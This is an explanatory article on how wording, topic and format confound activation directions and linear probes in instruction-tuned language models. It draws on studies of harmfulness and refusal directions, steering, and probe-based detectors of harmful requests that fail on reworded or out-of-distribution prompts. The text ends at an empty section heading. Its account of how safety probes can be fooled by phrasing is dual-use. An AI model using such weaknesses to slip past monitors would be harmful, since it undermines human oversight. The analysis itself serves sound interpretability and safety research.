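# Lexical and topic confounds in activation directions of instruction-tuned language models

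## What an activation direction is and how wording can confound it

Language models convert text into long lists of numbers, called activations, to predict what comes next. An activation direction is a vector in the space of those numbers that researchers take to represent a concept, state or behaviour, such as harm, honesty or refusal. Researchers usually find one by running the model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, then subtracting the second group's activations from the first's. These texts form the extraction set.

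A researcher looking for a direction for harmful requests might subtract a model's activations on a cake recipe from its activations on "How can I kill a person?". The resulting vector may encode harm, the word "kill", the topic of violence, or all three, and the subtraction can't separate them. Replacing the recipe with "How can I kill a Python process?" largely removes the effect of the word "kill", which now appears in both prompts, but the topics still differ because one question is about people and the other about software. This second contrast comes from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that Tsatsos (2026) uses to train detectors of harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) states that a two-item contrast "rarely lands on a single axis".

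Using more texts averages out accidental differences in phrasing, but not systematic differences. If every harmful text is about violence and every harmless one is about baking, even a thousand pairs can't establish whether the direction represents harmfulness or topic.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding, so "kill" gets the same embedding in every sentence. The model's layers then adjust that vector to the context. Barolo gives the example of "bank", whose vector starts out the same in sentences about rivers and deposits but ends up very different.

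The adjustment works by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name residual stream to the running sum of a token's embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each token position has its own stream, a vector of 4,096 numbers in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. At position $t$, layer $l$ does the following:

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

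The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP term, a small feed-forward network, transforms what is already at the position. Because every layer adds to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A trace of the embedding of "kill" can therefore survive through many layers, and attention can copy it to later positions. So even if a researcher reads both texts at an identical token, such as a final question mark, the activations can still reflect differences in wording.

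Most of the models discussed here are instruction-tuned, meaning that after learning to continue text, they were trained further to follow requests, usually in a chat format. A chat template surrounds the user's text with fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. In Llama 3.1, the prompt ends with four such tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Because every prompt ends with these tokens, they are a convenient place to measure activations.

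### From activations to a direction

Let $h(x)$ be the activation for text $x$ at a chosen layer and position, $P$ the texts with the concept and $N$ the texts without it. The difference-in-means direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Texts with the concept give (3, 5) and (5, 5), and texts without it give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is $v$ = (3, 4). If the first number tracked harm and the second tracked the word "kill", the word would contribute more to this "harm direction" than harm would.

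Many researchers build the extraction set from pairs. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) take a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON, and average the activation differences over many such pairs. Both versions mention Messi, so that topic cancels out. On the same pairs, averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two class means, although *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists them as separate methods. Pairing therefore affects the vector only through the choice of texts.

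To score a new text, we project its activation onto the direction. We scale $v$ to length one, which gives (0.6, 0.8) here, multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the scaled $v$, and add the products. An activation of (2, 3) scores 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. An activation of (6, 0) also scores 3.6, because the projection ignores any difference at right angles to the direction.

Cosine similarity compares the angle between two directions and ignores their length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, it is 0.96 between (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 between (3, 4) and (4, −3). It is less reliable in real models than in this example because a few coordinates of the residual stream hold very large values and can dominate it. Tsatsos compared the same direction in a model and its successors, and found that raw cosines within one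 model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were in the training set. He chose not to interpret these values and relied instead on cosines taken after rescaling each coordinate.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well the scores separate two classes. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. If three harmful prompts score 7, 5.8 and 1.5 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0.8, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a direction for the word "kill" would have a high AUROC on any test set in which harmful prompts contain that word and harmless ones do not.

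The other standard tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$, a projection onto the weight vector $w$ plus an offset, and $w$ can also serve as a direction. The two methods can give different directions, because the difference in means uses only the class averages, whereas training a probe adjusts $w$ to whatever combination of coordinates best separates the examples. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares the methods by splitting the topics of its extraction set in half, computing a direction from each half and measuring how closely the two halves' directions agree. For one model on English text, read at the last token, agreement was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. The comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because it uses the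 layer where they agreed best. Still, a direction that changes this much between halves depends a good deal on the particular topics in its extraction set.

Finding directions by subtraction is older than chat models. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to arithmetic on word vectors in 2013 and to "smile" directions in image generators in 2016. Alain and Bengio also described linear probes in 2016. Turner and colleagues brought the subtraction to language models with vectors as simple as the activations for "Love" minus those for "Hate". By 2024, researchers routinely used it to study refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy.

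### Which token to read

Researchers mostly read activations either at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or as the mean over all tokens of a response. Stolfo and colleagues use the last prompt token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the model answer each user prompt twice, once under an aligned system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and once under a malicious one, and averages the activations over each answer.

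Wording affects these two readings in different ways. The last template token is the same in both texts, so any difference between their activations there must have come through attention from earlier in the prompt. In a response mean, each activation holds information about its own token as well as the context, so the average for an answer full of apologies partly reflects the word "sorry". To reduce this confound, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each activation from the positive texts with its nearest neighbour among the negative ones before subtracting, in the hope that the token information cancels.

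Taking activations a few tokens later can change what a direction represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took activations from three chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it. At each position, they computed one average for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then compared these averages with activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, these exceptions were mostly closer to the average that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the template, they were closer to the average that matched the model's decision to refuse or comply. An ordinary extraction set of refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts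 would therefore give something close to a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. A researcher who used only one position could label the resulting direction as either harmfulness or refusal.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested how the choice of token used to find a direction affects steering, which means adding the direction to the activations during generation to see how behaviour changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the prompts and fitting algorithm fixed and varied only which of the four closing template tokens they read the activations from. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, steering succeeded with 74.5% of the directions taken at the marker that opens the header and about 10% of those taken at the marker that closes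 it. For moods, the rates were 72.5% and 99%. If a direction taken at one token fails to steer the model, that is therefore poor evidence that the model has no direction for the concept.

### Lexical, topic and format confounds

A confound here is a difference between the two halves of the extraction set that coincides with the concept. Subtracting one half's activations from the other's leaves both the confound and the concept in the result, because both differ between the halves.

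A lexical confound is a difference in words between the two halves of an extraction set. The sets of Davarmanesh and colleagues have a severe one, because every prompt in the positive half opens with a sentence such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" and no prompt in the other half does. A direction extracted from such a set could represent the fear or only the presence of the sentence.

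A topic confound is a difference in subject matter, and it can remain even when the label can't be guessed from any single word. Turner and colleagues showed that a topic can have a direction that steers the model. A vector made from the word "weddings" led GPT-2-XL to mention weddings in over 90% of its continuations, against about 2% without it. A direction may also pick up a topic associated with the concept it is meant to represent. When Stolfo and colleagues checked which output tokens their "answer in Urdu" direction made more likely, the top tokens were "Islam", "Pakistan" and "Pak", while the direction for German favoured German function words such as "die" and "im". They took the lists as an early sign that the directions captured the instructions. The German list supports that reading, but the Urdu list fits a direction for Pakistan about as well as one for a language, even though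 both prompts in each pair contained the same request.

A format confound is a difference in layout or template. For example, the cake recipe is a list of ingredients and steps, while the question about killing is a single line. A difference in length is also a format confound, because a prefix on one side shifts the position of every later token. Davarmanesh and colleagues suspect that position alone can produce differences unrelated to the concept.

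Researchers can reduce confounds by using a constrained task, in which they set the wording, the answer options or the output. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which concerns whether models represent that someone is testing them, uses 204 multiple-choice prompts that contrast evaluation with deployment. It reads the activation at the closing parenthesis of the chosen answer, because readings at a fixed index had often landed on padding or the end-of-sequence token. This design removes differences in the length and style of free responses, and the token read is always the same. But the answer letter comes right before that token, so the letter is a confound if it appears more often with one label than the other. A direction found with multiple-choice items may also hold only for such items.

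A naturalistic task uses ordinary prompts or free responses, whose wording and topic vary as they do in real use. The label therefore cannot coincide with a single template, and the direction is at least computed from the kind of text people will apply it to. However, vocabulary, subject and length can vary with the concept. For example, each pair of answers under aligned and malicious system prompts shares the same user request, so the request's topic cancels, but a malicious answer tends to use different words from a helpful one, and all of those words contribute to the mean.

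### Containing, encoding and using

Papers on activation directions often don't distinguish between three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the activations contain information about the concept. A probe that predicts the label on new texts is enough to show this, but the residual stream holds so much of the input that the activations often contain information about the words and topic too. A stronger claim is that the direction encodes the concept rather than something that correlated with it in the extraction set. This requires the projection onto the direction to follow the concept even when words, topic and layout no longer do. A further claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that its behaviour depends on it. The evidence for this comes from intervening on the activations, either by steering or by ablation, which removes their component along the direction.

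Tsatsos states explicitly that he measures no behaviour and runs no causal test. His probes therefore provide evidence only about what the activations contain. Comparing them with classifiers that receive only the text indicates how much of that information goes beyond the words. The amount is smaller on a second prompt set than on XSTest.

A successful intervention also doesn't establish what a direction encodes. The weddings vector reliably changes behaviour, but it is a topic vector. If it had come from a contrast between happy and unhappy texts, with all the happy ones set at weddings, it might well have passed a steering test for happiness.

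Zhao and colleagues designed an intervention that distinguishes harmfulness from refusal. They appended a question to harmless instructions, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, so that the model would ordinarily answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". This is hard to explain if the two directions represent one concept, but it leaves open whether "harmfulness" is the right name for the first. The harmful instructions came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. There is some evidence against a purely lexical reading. The harmless prompts that the models refused came from XSTest and contain alarming words, yet their activations at the end of the instruction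 still lay mostly on the harmless side. A topic reading is harder to exclude, because a prompt like "how to kill the lights in my room?" contains an alarming word but is about lighting, so a direction that tracked topic could also place it on the harmless side.

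## How word and topic imbalance enters a mean difference

How far a confound pulls a direction away from the concept depends on how unevenly the confounding word or topic is spread over the two sets, and on how strongly the activations respond to it. A simple formula shows both effects. Write the activation for a text as

$$h = b + y\,c + s\,w + k\,t + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a baseline common to all texts, $c$ is the vector that the concept adds, $w$ is the vector for one characteristic word, such as "kill", and $t$ is the vector for a topic, such as violence. The numbers $y$, $s$ and $k$ are 1 if the text has the concept, the word and the topic, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The noise term $\varepsilon$ is everything else that varies from text to text, and it averages to zero.

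Let $p_1$ be the share of texts containing the word in the set with the concept, and $p_0$ the share in the set without it. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the same shares for the topic. Apart from noise, the first set then has the mean $b + c + p_1 w + q_1 t$ and the second has the mean $b + p_0 w + q_0 t$. Subtracting gives

$$v = c + (p_1 - p_0)\,w + (q_1 - q_0)\,t$$

Subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's cancels the baseline and the contribution of any word that is equally common in both sets. If a word is more common in one set, its vector remains in the result, multiplied by the difference between its frequencies in the two sets. The same is true of topics. Pairing works by making these frequencies equal across the sets.

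### A worked example

Suppose the topics match, $c$ and $w$ are at right angles, and their lengths are 1 and 3. If the word occurs in 90% of the texts with the concept and 10% of the others, the gap is 0.8. The direction then has a component of 1 along $c$ and of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 along $w$, so its cosine with $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 2.4^2}} = \frac{1}{2.6} \approx 0.385$$

That is an angle of about 67 degrees, so the "concept direction" is mostly a word direction. If the gap falls to 10 points, the component along $w$ falls to 0.3 and the cosine rises to 0.958. The word and the concept contribute equally when the gap is about 33 points.

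The contaminated direction can even score higher than the true concept vector $c$ on test texts similar to the extraction set. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the test texts have the same 90% and 10% shares as the extraction set. The contaminated direction then has an AUROC of about 0.91 and $c$ only 0.76, so a researcher who chose between them by test score would pick the wrong one. On test texts where the word appears in half of each class, the contaminated direction drops to 0.56, while $c$ stays at 0.76.

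### Why more texts don't remove the bias

With $n$ texts in each set, the noise in the mean difference has variance $2/n$ per coordinate, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while the gap $p_1 - p_0$ stays the same. The table gives the approximate cosine between the mean difference and $c$ for the same example in a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates.

| Texts per set | No gap | 10-point gap | 80-point gap |
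|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.958 | 0.385 |

The number of texts needed depends on the assumed noise, and noise in real activations is neither equal nor independent across coordinates. The last row does not depend on the noise.

A confound can make a direction look more reliable. If two researchers each collect 10,000 texts per set with an 80-point gap, the cosine between their directions is about 0.89. With no gap, it is 0.55, because the directions then share only the short vector $c$ and not the long vector $w$. Agreement between two halves of an extraction set, or the stability of a direction computed from many thousands of stories, therefore shows that noise is low but is no evidence that the direction represents the concept.

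### What a classifier changes

Some classifiers correct part of the bias. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two classes, adjusts the mean difference for how much the activations vary within each class. In this example, it divides each component of the mean difference by that component's within-class variance.

Within each class, the variance along $c$ is 1, all from noise. The variance along $w$ is 1.81 in both classes, because differences in whether texts contain the word add 3² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81 to the noise. Dividing by the variance shrinks the component along $w$ from 2.4 to 2.4 / 1.81 ≈ 1.33, which raises the cosine with $c$ from 0.385 to about 0.60.

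The correction comes from the 10% of texts with the concept that lack the word and the 10% of texts without the concept that contain it. If the word occurred in every text of one set and in none of the other, the variance along $w$ would fall to 1, and the classifier would return the same direction as the mean difference, with a cosine of 0.32.

Even with exceptions, the cosine does not reach 1 while a gap remains, because the word still helps the classifier predict the label. A stronger word signal can make the correction more effective. If $w$ had length 10, the cosine would be 0.12 for the mean difference and 0.78 for the classifier. Many linear probes use logistic regression, which follows a different formula but also fits the labels better by using words that predict them.

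### How long word identity lasts across layers

The length of $w$ was an assumption in these examples. In a real model, the length depends on how much information about the word remains at the layer where the researcher reads the activation.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on the residual streams of 25 models to predict a word's lexeme, or dictionary form, so "walk" and "walked" share a label. They ran whole sentences through each model and took the activation at the word being classified. The table gives the probes' accuracy on held-out English examples at five depths for five instruction-tuned models.

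| Instruction-tuned model | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

In BERT-Base, a much older model, accuracy falls steadily from 0.86 to 0.51. In most of the newer models, it drops markedly by the middle layers and then partly recovers, though in Llama-3-8B it barely dips. Li and Subramani summarise their results as a decline with depth, which is accurate from the first layer to the last but leaves out the dip and understates how much lexical information remains. At the final layer of the newer models, a probe can still identify the lexeme of about two thirds or more of the words.

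In a control that complicates this reading, they gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct at half depth, accuracy on the real labels was only 0.14 higher than on the random ones. They conclude that the probes mostly exploit surface correlations rather than lexical structure such as the link between "walk" and "walked". This does little to reduce the concern about lexical confounds, because a probe can learn a random label for a word form only by recognising the word form.

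Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a similar curve with a stricter task, in which the probe had to recover the exact token from the activation at that token's position. Across models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, accuracy was high in the first layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network. It then partly recovered before falling again near the output.

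A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues is evidence against reading directions from the middle layers, even though $w$ should be shortest there. They took triplets such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and a third sentence identical to the first except that the motorcycle is outside. A layer passes if the two sentences with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. Layers at every depth failed on some triplets, and failures were most frequent in the middle layers, where the token was also hardest to recover.

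At least two explanations could reconcile these results. First, $c$ may shrink along with $w$, which would fit the same layers' worse results on several benchmarks of meaning, including text classification and retrieval. The cosine in the formula depends on the ratio of the two lengths, not on $w$ alone. Second, the token probe must pick one token out of the whole vocabulary. This is a much stricter requirement than for a confound, since a word contaminates a direction as soon as its presence shifts the average.

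Both sets of probes read the activation at the word's own position, so their results are most relevant to directions computed from response means. The triplet test is more informative about directions read at the last token, because Rizwan and colleagues ran it on both the last token and the mean over all tokens. The last token generally did worse, most clearly on sentences stating facts about named people and places.

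Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, give an example of how wording can dominate a last-token activation. They took a web article about ice climbing and found the ten articles, out of about 2,000, with the most similar activations at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. These articles had almost nothing to do with climbing or with one another, but many ended with a variant of "Follow us on Twitter". At layer 30, the ten nearest articles were entirely different, and the researchers found no surface feature linking them, though they allow that they may have missed one. This is a single article, but it shows that the confound in a direction may depend on the layer, so a check at one layer may not hold at another.

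Instruction tuning seems to change little of this on ordinary text. Li and Subramani tested four pairs of base and tuned models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and lexeme accuracy within each pair differed by at most 0.034 at each of the five depths. On the triplet test, base and tuned models performed similarly up to about the middle layers, and then the tuned models improved faster.

Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version and found that corresponding layers grouped web articles in similar ways at all depths, but that the later layers were much less alike on prompts written to test instruction following. Most directions in instruction-tuned models come from prompts like these, so probing results on ordinary sentences may be a poor guide to how much word identity remains in the later layers.

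### Attention heads that name the task

So far, the word has been a nuisance that enters through the texts. Sometimes the model itself produces lexical content and then uses it.

The attention term in each layer is a sum of contributions from units called heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, decoded each head's contribution by treating it as if it were the model's final activation and listing the tokens it would make most likely. For some heads, these tokens named the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 of layer 16 gives "cities" for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and "companies" for a prompt about who produces the Mini E. Another head gives "opposite" for a prompt about the antonym of "push".

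Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head counts for a task if its ten top tokens include a word from a prepared list on at least 10% of the prompts. They looked for such heads in 17 simple tasks, using prompts that describe the task and prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of a task's heads. Head 25 again gives "cities" on the prompt with examples. The residual stream therefore contains a vector for "city" that a classifier could not find from the prompt's words alone, because "city" is not among them.

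These heads also affect behaviour. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task, scaled them up and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

In a test on programming problems, moderately strengthening the "Python" heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. Strengthening them further made the output degenerate into repetitions of the word "Python". Whether the vector works as an instruction or as a plain word can therefore depend on its strength.

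In the formula, this kind of lexical content is part of $c$. The model adds the vector for "city" whenever the task is to name a capital, whether or not the word is in the text, so the vector's coefficient is $y$ rather than $s$. Balancing the words in the extraction set won't remove it, and subtracting the component along "city" from the direction could remove something the model uses to do the task.

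When a direction decodes to a word related to the concept, the word may have come from an imbalance in the texts, or the model may have supplied it. One way to tell is to check whether the component for that word is still present in texts that express the concept without using the word.

It is unclear how far this extends to the concepts that safety researchers study. The tasks include translation, plurals and the occupations of famous people, all of which have obvious one-word names, but none of the 17 concerns harm, honesty or refusal. The method also misses any task information that does not decode into words, and the wide range of effects suggests that the heads contribute only a little on some tasks.

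Yang and colleagues also found the heads in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so they are not a product of instruction tuning. The base models had fewer of them on most tasks, but they were in largely the same places and had comparable effects on behaviour.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is additive, meaning that a word contributes the same vector whatever else is in the text. In real models the context matters, so "kill" may add something extra in harmful requests. Call that extra vector $u$ and add a term $y\,s\,u$ to the activation. The mean difference becomes

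$$v = c + (p_1 - p_0)\,w + p_1\,u + (q_1 - q_0)\,t$$

If every prompt in both sets contains "kill", with one set about killing a person and the other about killing a Python process, $w$ cancels completely in the mean difference but $u$ remains in full. Whether $u$ is a confound is debatable. It plausibly represents the violent sense of the word, which is part of what makes those requests harmful, but a direction that relies on it may miss harmful requests about fraud.

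The formula's second simplification is that it is linear. It assumes that the concept adds one fixed vector, and that a word counts the same whether it occurs once or ten times. If a concept takes several forms with different vectors, the mean difference is their average, which may match none of them well. Some word information may also take a form that a linear method can't detect. Li and Subramani found that small non-linear probes were slightly more accurate than linear ones at most depths, but part of that advantage seemed to come from memorisation, because it was even larger on random labels.

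Finally, the single word stands in for a whole vocabulary. With many words, the middle term becomes the sum of their vectors, each multiplied by that word's gap in frequency. Suppose 50 words are each 5 points more common in one set, too small a gap for any of them to stand out to someone reading the texts, and each has a vector of length 3. If the vectors are at right angles to each other, their weighted sum has a length of about 1.06, and the mean difference has a cosine of 0.69 with $c$. If they point the same way, as words for violence partly might, the sum has a length of 7.5 and the cosine falls to 0.13.

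## How much the words alone predict

A vocabulary difference spread over 50 words is hard for a reader to notice, but a simple classifier can find it. Researchers therefore often train two classifiers on the same labels, one on the model's activations (the probe) and one on the words alone (the text-only baseline). If the baseline predicts the labels as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the activations offer more than vocabulary.

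### Building a text-only baseline

Both classifiers need the same labels and the same split into training and test texts, because otherwise one may have an easier test. In XSTest, each type of safe prompt has a matching type of unsafe prompt that uses the same alarming words. If "kill" prompts appeared in both the training and the test texts, either classifier could do well by memorizing particular phrases. Tsatsos therefore sorts the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe match. He trains on seven groups and tests on the eighth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once.

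The next step is to turn each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the training texts. With TF-IDF, each number is based on how often the word occurs in the text, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. In scikit-learn, the software library that Tsatsos uses, the standard weight is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = \ln\frac{1+n}{1+n_w} + 1$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 399 training prompts, of which 199 contain "how" and 19 contain "kill". The weight is $\ln(400/200) + 1 \approx 1.69$ for "how" and $\ln(400/20) + 1 \approx 4.00$ for "kill". The library then scales each text's list to length one, so that long texts don't get larger numbers than short ones.

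Finally, the researcher trains the same kind of classifier on these lists as on the activations. Tsatsos uses logistic regression, which here learns one weight per word. Both classifiers score the same held-out texts, and the difference between their AUROCs measures how much better the activation probe predicts than the words alone.

A probe's margin over a text-only baseline depends on how good the baseline is. Tsatsos tested four such baselines on XSTest. Single words gave an AUROC of 0.679, and adding pairs of neighbouring words raised it only to 0.680. Sequences of three to five characters, which let the classifier recognise the "kill" in "killing", gave 0.728. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, close to chance. Tsatsos compares his probes with the character baseline, the strongest of the four. Their margin over the single-word baseline would have been about 0.05 larger.

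### Measuring overlap between texts

A text-only baseline measures whether words alone predict a label. Similarity between the extraction texts and the test items also matters, because a direction that tracks only the words they share can pass the test.

One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of content words that two texts share divided by the number of different content words in the two together:

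$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Content words are the words left after dropping those such as "how", "to" and "a". "How to make a bomb" leaves "make" and "bomb", and "How to make bread" leaves "make" and "bread". The two requests share one of three distinct content words, so their similarity is 0.33. "How to build an explosive" means nearly the same thing as the bomb request, but the two share no content words, so their similarity is 0.

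Sentence embeddings are meant to detect such paraphrases. A separate neural network is trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, and the researcher takes the cosine between the two sentences' vectors. The cosine should be high for the sentences about the bomb and the explosive. However, topic, meaning and style all affect it, so the researcher can't tell from a high cosine which of these the sentences share.

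Sentence form can still be a confound when overlap on these measures is low. Jaccard similarity over content words ignores punctuation and many of the small words that mark a question, a command or a first-person statement, and sentence embeddings mostly reflect meaning. If every text with the concept and every positive test item is a question, a direction for questions could pass the test even if the two sets shared no content words.

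### Probes for harmful requests

Several research groups have proposed probes as low-compute detectors of harmful requests and reported almost perfect accuracy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined this result in instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They paired a public collection of harmful requests with a collection of ordinary instructions or factual questions, and trained a classifier on the last layer's activation at the last token. When the test prompts came from the same two collections, its accuracy was above 98%.

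They then gave the same task to naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. It counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in each class, then assigns a new text to the class in which its words are more probable. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of collections. The probes' high accuracy was therefore weak evidence that they detected harm, because counting words was almost enough to tell the two collections apart.

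The probes did much worse on collections they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions, together with one of two sets of harmful prompts. On Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, accuracy was 79% to 95%, a loss of 4 to 21 percentage points. On the harmful prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench, it was 0% to 43%, a loss of 56 to 99 points. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands, so the probes may have missed the new harmful prompts because they had learned to associate questions with harm.

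Despite these losses, the probes may have had useful information about the new prompts. Each of the three test collections contains only one class, so a classifier that labeled every prompt harmless would be 100% accurate on Dolly and 0% accurate on HarmBench. The low accuracies mean that most harmful prompts scored below the threshold the probe learned in training. The harmful prompts might still have scored higher than the harmless ones, and an AUROC would have shown whether they did.

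A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The rewording may also have brought the prompts closer to Alpaca's style, but that too would be an effect of phrasing. Measuring content-word overlap can miss this kind of similarity, because the nouns that indicated harm had changed and only the sentence structure remained.

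Trigger words also affected the probes' classifications. The probes classified 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about killing a Python process, as harmful.

Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest itself, a more demanding extraction set because alarming words don't reveal the label. He then tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals, using 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labelled harmless and 655 labelled toxic. The table gives each probe's AUROC on each set and the share of the harmless OR-Bench prompts it flagged as unsafe.

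| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes beat the baseline by 0.15 to 0.20, and did so in all eight groups for all four models. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, where the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the baseline overlap. These are base models, but instruction tuning changes the results little. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the instruction-tuned versions, the probes' AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.69 to 0.85.

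The probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. At the threshold where a probe assigns equal probability to "safe" and "unsafe", the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Some of the apparent false positives may be debatable, because the OR-Bench labels come from an automated moderation procedure rather than an independent judgement of harm.

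Tsatsos also found that thresholds transfer poorly between datasets, which is relevant to the low accuracies that Wang and colleagues found. Thresholds set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probe for the largest model caught 34%, although it ranked the toxic prompt higher in 84% of pairs of toxic and harmless prompts (an AUROC of 0.84).

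### Why the margin depends on the test set

The choice of harmless prompts has a large effect on a probe's AUROC. Tsatsos tested the same probes on the same toxic OR-Bench prompts, but replaced the harmless prompts that sound harmful with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The AUROC of every probe rose to between 0.94 and 0.998.

An easy test also limits how large a margin can be. If words alone reach an AUROC of 0.98, even a probe that detects harm perfectly can exceed that score by only 0.02. Wang and colleagues' first experiment was close to this situation, since naive Bayes was often more than 95% accurate. A small margin on such a test provides almost no information about the probe. On OR-Bench, the text-only baseline reached only 0.64, so the Llama probe could have scored much higher. Its margin of 0.03 is therefore much stronger evidence that it used little information beyond the words.

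Both kinds of classifier were trained on XSTest, and both did worse on OR-Bench, whose prompts were written by different authors using a different method. The text-only baseline lost about 0.09, while the probes lost between 0.09 and 0.24. Some of what the probes had picked up beyond the words therefore seems specific to XSTest, such as how its contrasts are built. A lack of training data does not explain the larger loss, because the probes for the OR-Bench test were trained on all eight groups of XSTest prompts rather than seven. Tsatsos recommends reporting a text-only baseline on the same evaluation as the probe and on at least one dataset that the probe was not trained on.

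### Comparisons for other concepts

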